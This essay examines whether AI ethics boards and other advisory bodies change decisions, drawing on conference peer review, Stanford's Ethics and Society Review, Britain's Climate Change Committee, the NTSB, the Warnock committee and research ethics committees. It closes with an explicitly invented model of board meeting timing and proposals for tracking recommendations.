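More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests was willing to write similar software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers hadn't controlled which students knew the story, so those who did may have been more interested in ethics, but real cases could be worth trying in training.

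The experiment is a reason to expect little from a committee that only circulates principles. Reviewing a particular product also involves asking questions, pointing out dangers the developers missed and checking whether anyone fixed them.

### Reviewers who lose their leverage

Studies of academic conferences come closer to testing that kind of review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. Its reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. The researchers could therefore compare what authors wrote before and after review.

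They found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and traced 446 of those to later public versions. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In only 76 (17%) had they made a relevant change to the research or how they handled it, such as removing people's identities from data or adding a safety test.

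Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers could easily miss it. The researchers want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

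The 17% only roughly measures the reviewers' influence. It overstates that influence if some authors would have made the changes anyway, and understates it if others abandoned a project because of a flag, since abandoned projects never reappear. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case leaving the research unchanged was reasonable. The study leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had the best reason to satisfy the reviewers. Only three of the 25 authors the researchers invited to an interview replied. Even so, the study provides stronger evidence than most in the field because it compares documents instead of relying on authors' memories.

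### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University reviews AI research much earlier, before funding it. Researchers who apply for a grant from its institute for human-centred AI must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one, and the panel either clears it or asks the researchers to respond. The institute releases the grant only after this process is complete, but it still makes the final decision.

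Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for revisions to 16 of them (39%), including all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on those least likely to drop out, and that schools might use it to replace teachers. The researchers promised to consult experts on educational equality and to design the system for use with a teacher in the room.

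Other promises were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, which would do little to stop an employer from misusing the sensors.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through review again, although 37% of those who had not been asked to revise would do so only if review were required. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, including one who was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more were too early in their projects to name one but expected the review to influence their work.

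The 58% is based on what researchers said about themselves, while the 17% from the conference study comes from comparing papers, so the two figures can't show that early review works three times as well. Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the Stanford review, also note that they didn't know how much researchers had thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, so the first year doesn't show what would happen if it tried to stop one.

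The review is still running. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. It also reported that bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but not how many projects had changed. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* asks applicants for an ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

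A company could not copy this exactly, because its product teams don't apply for grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it could require a review before granting something else that teams want, such as permission to hire.

### What the designs can't show

Most of this research depends on what people say about their own work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews. Only three observed people at work while questioning them about it, and two ran controlled experiments. Ethics staff know the obstacles well, but they have reasons to exaggerate both the resistance they meet and the good they do. Their managers have reasons to understate problems.

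Almost none of the studies compares organisations that have a board with similar ones that don't. Even that comparison could mislead, since careful companies are more likely to create boards. A company could run a fairer test by sending its most dangerous products to the board as usual, choosing at random which of the others the board reviews, and counting the changes and later failures in each group. A useful comparison would need many products, which a large software company might have but a laboratory that releases a handful of frontier models would not.

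More simply, Stanford could now have someone outside the university compare what researchers promised the panel with the papers and software their projects later produced. It has those promises on file, along with more than 160 proposals and the panel's requests.

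## What would make an advisory body change decisions?

Stanford's reviewers can ask researchers for changes because the researchers are waiting for their money. Most AI ethics boards control nothing the company is waiting for, but a company could give its board that kind of control when setting it up. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts the choices a company faces into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. The paper argues for some options over others but does not test any, so the best evidence on what works comes from bodies outside AI that have kept records for decades.

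### Five design choices

An ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases looks the most useful, because a company that finds a dangerous fault before release can still hold the model back, but the board's members must understand the test results. Advice to directors can cover broader matters, such as investors or military contracts, but achieves little if the directors care mainly about profit. Helping with risk assessments can backfire, since other teams may check less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

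A board's legal structure affects both its independence and its access to information. An external board is a separate organisation, and its contract with a company can make its decisions binding. But few companies will sign such a contract, and a company that breaks it may only have to pay damages. An external board could also serve several companies and learn from all of them, but it sees only what is public or what each company chooses to share. An internal board finds things out more easily because its members know whom to ask, but managers can disband it and its members may suffer for unpopular advice.

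Schuett and colleagues consider the choice of members crucial, and Google's council shows how quickly a bad choice can end a board. They suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should pick the first members, after which the board should choose its own. This keeps the company from gradually filling the board with friends, although a board that picks its own successors may end up with people who all think alike. Most boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members. Senior people are listened to more readily but have less time. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, and a member who attended both earned $15,000. Two meetings may be enough for general advice, but not for examining a complicated model.

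An advisory board's decision rules can determine whether it changes what a company does. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if the rule counts only those present and seven attend, four votes are enough. If the quorum is too high, the board may be unable to decide anything, and in practice the company then goes ahead. The same happens if only the company can call an extra meeting. The company must also settle whether the board's decisions bind it. One compromise lets the company's directors override the board, but only by a majority at least as large as the board's.

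Money and information are the resources that matter most. If the company pays the board directly, it can threaten to withdraw the funding, so Schuett and colleagues prefer a trust that receives several years' funding in advance, as Meta's Oversight Board has. Companies can also withhold information, send it late or hide it in long documents. Managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic, so a board should compare several sources. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective.

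### A duty to reply in public

Britain's Climate Change Committee has no power over ministers, but the Climate Change Act 2008 obliges them to answer it. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every summer, and the government must publish a response. A stricter "comply or explain" rule covers carbon budgets, the legal limits on Britain's emissions over five years. Ministers must set each budget at the level the committee recommends or publish their reasons for choosing a different one.

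Ministers have a strong record of following the committee's advice on the budgets, and they did so again in June 2026. The government proposed a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038–2042, about 87% below 1990 levels, and a minister told MPs that it had accepted the committee's advice on the level, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). The Commons approved the limit by 238 votes to 94, as CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports.

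Its other recommendations have fared much worse. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined how the government answered the recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020. The government accepted 23% of them, and only 2% in full, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. These figures count written acceptances, and the study did not check how many the government carried out.

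A duty to reply therefore doesn't guarantee much agreement. The budgets probably do better because each is a single number that the law requires by a certain date, and Parliament votes on it. A minister who rejects the number has to propose another and defend it, but can turn down a recommendation to subsidise heat pumps by describing existing schemes.

The polite paragraphs can also produce an impressive statistic. In 2023 the government claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations, mostly through commitments it had already made, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. That figure covers a different year and different recommendations from the 23%, so both could be accurate, but the 85% is the government's assessment of its own work.

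The Climate Change Committee now numbers its recommendations and later grades progress on each, from "good progress" to "no progress". According to its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), the Welsh government has made good or moderate progress on 12 of 16 recommendations, and Northern Ireland's government on 4 of 18. A politician in Belfast can use that comparison. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) studied every mention of the committee in Parliament between 2008 and 2018. It found that politicians used the committee's analysis to hold the government to account, with little evidence that the analysis merely justified what ministers had already decided.

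Critics think the committee has too much influence. The Institute of Economic Affairs objected in *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) that the committee's pronouncements had spread into subjects such as foreign aid. The Conservatives and Reform now want to scrap Britain's climate goals, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026). A future Parliament could repeal the duty to reply along with the goals.

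An AI company has no Parliament to embarrass it, so it could explain every refusal with the words "commercial reasons" and perhaps go unpunished. It may also decide on a release within weeks, whereas the government had over a year to consider the committee's February 2025 advice on the latest budget, according to ECIU's *Analysis*. Comply or explain would suit AI only if the company had to publish its reasons before the release and address the board's specific objection. Some details would have to stay secret, because explaining why a security flaw is tolerable could help attackers find it.

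### Tracking every recommendation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It can't order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but it keeps a public record of what happened to each one and puts the recommendations and the replies to them in a free online database. *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* of the United States Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to say whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must give a timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets the department a shorter deadline of 30 days for urgent recommendations.

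The NTSB grades the replies to its recommendations itself, so it can reject a weak reply that the agency might have counted as a success. After a 2019 crash at an airline going through major changes, it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remind inspectors of the risks when an airline loses staff or merges. The FAA replied that it had already told all its employees about the accident in a daily bulletin. The NTSB pointed out that the bulletin had appeared before the recommendation and hadn't mentioned the guidance on those risks, and it closed the case as "unacceptable action". The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the exchange.

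The NTSB's headline acceptance rates are high. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These vary so little that they seem to be running totals. In 2025 the NTSB closed 125 recommendations, 113 (90%) as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable.

That calculation leaves out recommendations that are still open, so an agency that stalls for ten years without formally refusing doesn't lower the 90%. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with a reply that the NTSB considered unacceptable. The same agencies had satisfied the NTSB on only 36 that year. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

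Even the true successes show uptake rather than lives saved, since the NTSB doesn't formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, according to its *Status Definitions*. Tracking also can't make recipients act quickly. In January 2026 the NTSB issued 50 recommendations about the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter that had killed 67 people near Washington a year before. Six months later its chair complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. But the Secretary of Transportation had acted immediately on urgent recommendations that the NTSB issued within two months of the crash.

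AI companies could copy the database within a week, but the rest of the system would be harder to reproduce. The NTSB has a legal right to evidence, and a crash leaves wreckage that nobody can deny. When an AI system misbehaves, the company owns the logs. The NTSB also sends many of its recommendations to a regulator that can impose them on every airline, and the United States has no such regulator for AI. Most importantly, the NTSB learns from accidents that have already happened, which works well for a technology that fails often and on a limited scale but would be a poor way to learn about a catastrophe.

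### A narrow question before a law

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for the technology. In 1984 the committee proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the authority and adopted the limit.

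Few advisory bodies have had a clearer success than the committee that proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research. The number was partly arbitrary, although it falls just before the first trace of a nervous system. It gave Parliament something definite to vote on, which "respect for the embryo" would not have done. The advice also came when MPs needed some rule. In 1985 they voted by a large majority for a bill that would have stopped embryo research, and it failed only because it ran out of time. Scientists then campaigned for the 14-day limit as the alternative to a ban.

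The committee had asked the government to outlaw all surrogacy agencies, but Parliament banned only the commercial ones. The 14-day limit was easy for scientists to accept, because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for close to that long. Researchers came close only in 2016, and some then began asking for a longer limit.

An equivalent question for AI would be, for example, which tests a developer must pass before releasing a model that can design viruses. A committee could answer that much more usefully than a request for "principles". But the 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to check and means the same now as in 1984. A limit on the computing power used in training is just as easy to check, but it goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same amount. The Act also came six years after the Warnock report. At that pace, a law based on an AI committee's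 report on today's models would arrive in 2032.

### Approval as a condition

Research ethics committees can block a project, a power that most AI ethics boards lack. In the United States, a university that runs a federally funded study on people generally needs approval from such a committee before the study begins. The committee can approve the study, require changes or reject it. University officials can't overrule a rejection, though they can stop a study that the committee has approved. The committee must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can answer the committee's questions but can't otherwise take part in the review.

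Researchers who ignore a refusal from these committees risk losing their funding, so no acceptance rate is needed to show that the committees change decisions. It is harder to tell whether they make good decisions. Researchers once sought approval for the same low-risk study at 43 American veterans' clinics. One committee exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one and one rejected it as too dangerous, so they can't all have been right. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

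Some committees also work for profit, and researchers can choose among them. A veto has little effect if a company can take its proposal to a more agreeable committee. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office revealed that its investigators had made up a surgical gel and a company to sell it, then asked three commercial committees to approve a trial on people. Two refused, and the third approved it.

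The comparison with AI fails in an important way because research ethics committees protect the people in a study, who can usually refuse to take part. Federal rules tell the committees not to consider the long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. The people whom a new AI model might harm are mostly outsiders who never consented, which is why Stanford created a separate review for risks to society. A committee can also stop a study partway through, whereas a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

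An AI company pays for its own research, so no funder can make it wait for approval. A government could require it to wait through a licence, a cloud provider through its contract, or a large customer through its purchasing rules. Unless one of them does, the company's promise to wait for its advisory board's approval is voluntary.

### An invented example

Suppose a company gives its ethics board 21 days' notice before releasing a frontier model. The board meets once a quarter, or every 91 days, and the notice comes at a random point in that cycle. The chance that a meeting falls within the 21 days is 21 ÷ 91, or about 23%, so more than three-quarters of releases would go ahead without the board discussing them.

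The notice may not come at random. A company that wanted to avoid its board could give notice the day after a meeting, which would reduce the chance to zero without breaking any rule.

Suppose that one release has a serious fault, that the board would spot it if it met, and that the company would not delay the release without the board's advice. Suppose also that managers follow that advice 30% of the time if they can ignore it quietly, and 50% of the time if they must first publish their reasons for refusing. Both percentages are guesses. An on-call quorum is a fixed minimum of members, say five out of nine, who can meet online at short notice.

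| Rule | Board meets in time | Managers obey | Faulty release delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meetings, advice only | 23% | 30% | 7% |
| Quarterly meetings, veto | 23% | 100% | 23% |
| On-call quorum, advice only | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| On-call quorum, comply or explain | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| On-call quorum, veto | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With these numbers, a board that can only advise but always meets delays more faulty releases than a board with a veto that meets quarterly. The on-call quorum is by far the cheapest change in the table, and a company has no good reason to refuse it. Notice rules can also determine whether a board meets in time. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta's Oversight Board must give eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person, which wouldn't fit into 21 days, but only two days' notice of a remote one.

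A quarterly board's veto could instead require the company to wait for approval, with silence counting as a no. Then 77% of releases (70 ÷ 91) would miss their date, by 35 days on average. The average delay across all releases, including safe ones, would be about 27 days. Managers would soon, and understandably, look for a way around such a board.

The 100% in the last row is unrealistic because real boards miss some faults. If this board spotted only 60% of serious faults, a veto with an on-call quorum would delay 60% of faulty releases, and comply or explain would delay 30%. The table also leaves out false alarms, each of which would cause a delay under a veto.

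### Information, terms, budgets and dissent

A board can't spot a fault that the company hides from it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, yet they learned about the release of ChatGPT only afterwards. A board needs a written right to see test results and incident reports by a fixed date, and to question engineers without their managers in the room. The 21-day period should start only when the documents arrive, so that the company can't send them on the twentieth day and leave the board no time to review them.

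Members are more likely to say unwelcome things if nobody can remove them for it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal require a special majority and a reason such as a breach of the board's code, never a disagreement about substance. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A single longer term would be safer, because members who want to be reappointed have a reason to please whoever decides. Fixed terms only help if they are respected, however. Members of the NTSB serve five-year terms, but in May 2025 President Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

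A government or company can also weaken a board by letting its budget shrink or leaving seats empty, and few people will notice. Researchers have warned that lost funding and slow appointments could undermine even the Climate Change Committee (Research Professional News, *Climate change advice under threat, report finds*, 2018). The Pentagon's responsible AI office, for example, is understaffed. A company could protect its board by putting several years' funding in a trust and letting the board fill any seat the company leaves vacant for more than, say, 60 days.

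Conflict-of-interest rules should cover jobs as well as shares. Members should have to wait a year or two before they can join the company, a move one of Anthropic's trustees has made. These rules shrink the pool of candidates, because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for a company that builds them or hope to. A sensible compromise is to let some of these people give evidence without voting, as research ethics committees do.

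Members should also be able to publish a dissent. Three of Warnock's colleagues recorded their opposition to all embryo research, and Parliament still followed the majority. Outsiders can learn from a dissent how close the decision was and which arguments lost. Publishing one also lets outvoted members object and keep their seats, which the Axon board members who resigned gave up.

### What these rules cost

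The most obvious drawback of board review is delay, which isn't always justified. A model that finds software flaws may help protect hospitals as well as help criminals, so holding it back for a month can also do harm. A board could limit that harm by doing a quick check for minor updates and a full review for models with new dangerous abilities. Someone outside the team facing the deadline should decide which review each release gets.

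Regular contact can also lead to capture, in which reviewers come to see things as the company does. A board that reviews every release will get to know the engineers, learn their reasons and grow reluctant to disappoint them, though these relationships also help it find out what is going on. Replacing a few members each year reduces the risk of capture, but the board loses some experience.

Publicity makes people careful about what they say. An engineer who expects the minutes to appear online may not admit that nobody understands a test result. Meta's Oversight Board circulates its minutes only among its members, while the West Midlands committee publishes most of its minutes. An advisory body could publish its recommendation, the company's reply and any dissent but keep the discussion private, which would give outsiders most of what they need.

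The more power a board has, the more a company gains by avoiding it. The company could call a release a "preview", test the model abroad first, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 in India, or use the model only internally. The rules should therefore define a release by who can use the model and what the model can do. A company can also always close the board, but that would be more awkward if the board's contract guaranteed three months' notice and the right to publish every unresolved recommendation when it closes. Many companies would refuse to sign such a contract, and outsiders could learn something from that refusal about the kind of board those companies wanted.

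### What can bodies without a veto do?

The World Economic Forum and think tanks will not be given a veto over AI models, and they should not have one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has no veto either, and any organization willing to keep patient records could use most of its method.

A convening body could record each promise made at its meetings with a named owner, a deadline and the evidence that would prove it had been kept. "We will work together on safety" has none of these. A usable promise might be that a company's head of security will publish the results of an outside test of its newest model by 30 June 2027. Several companies met the deadline for the Seoul promises within days, which suggests that a date can work even without a penalty. When the date arrives, the convening body should grade the result and publish the company's reply next to the grade.

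The follow-up takes work. To keep its database current in 2025, the NTSB reviewed 132 responses, held 62 meetings and followed up with 138 emails and calls. The Forum already runs Davos, so it can manage that much. It also controls its guest list, so it could refuse a place on stage to anyone who hadn't reported on last year's promise. The Forum may be reluctant to embarrass companies that pay its fees. Some executives would also respond by promising less, but a few promises that somebody checks would still be more useful than a long unchecked list.

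Think tanks can learn from the recommendations that the British government accepted. According to the Tyndall Centre, these tended to be short and clear, with one action for one named addressee. Recommendations on adapting to climate change were nearly five times more likely to succeed if they were repeated, and repetition was the only thing that significantly predicted success. This may be partly because the committee repeated the ones it thought could succeed. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing by the same researchers, also advises sending recommendations to bodies that have the power to act on them. A think tank that wants compulsory tests before release should write to Congress, since the US government's AI testing centre can't require them.

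Once an AI bill exists, a think tank could publish a table comparing it with the think tank's own recommendations, and update the table whenever the text changed. The NTSB published such a table in 2026 for two American bills written in response to the Washington collision. A legislator could see from it in a minute that one bill required aircraft to carry equipment that displays nearby traffic, as the NTSB had recommended, and that the other did not.
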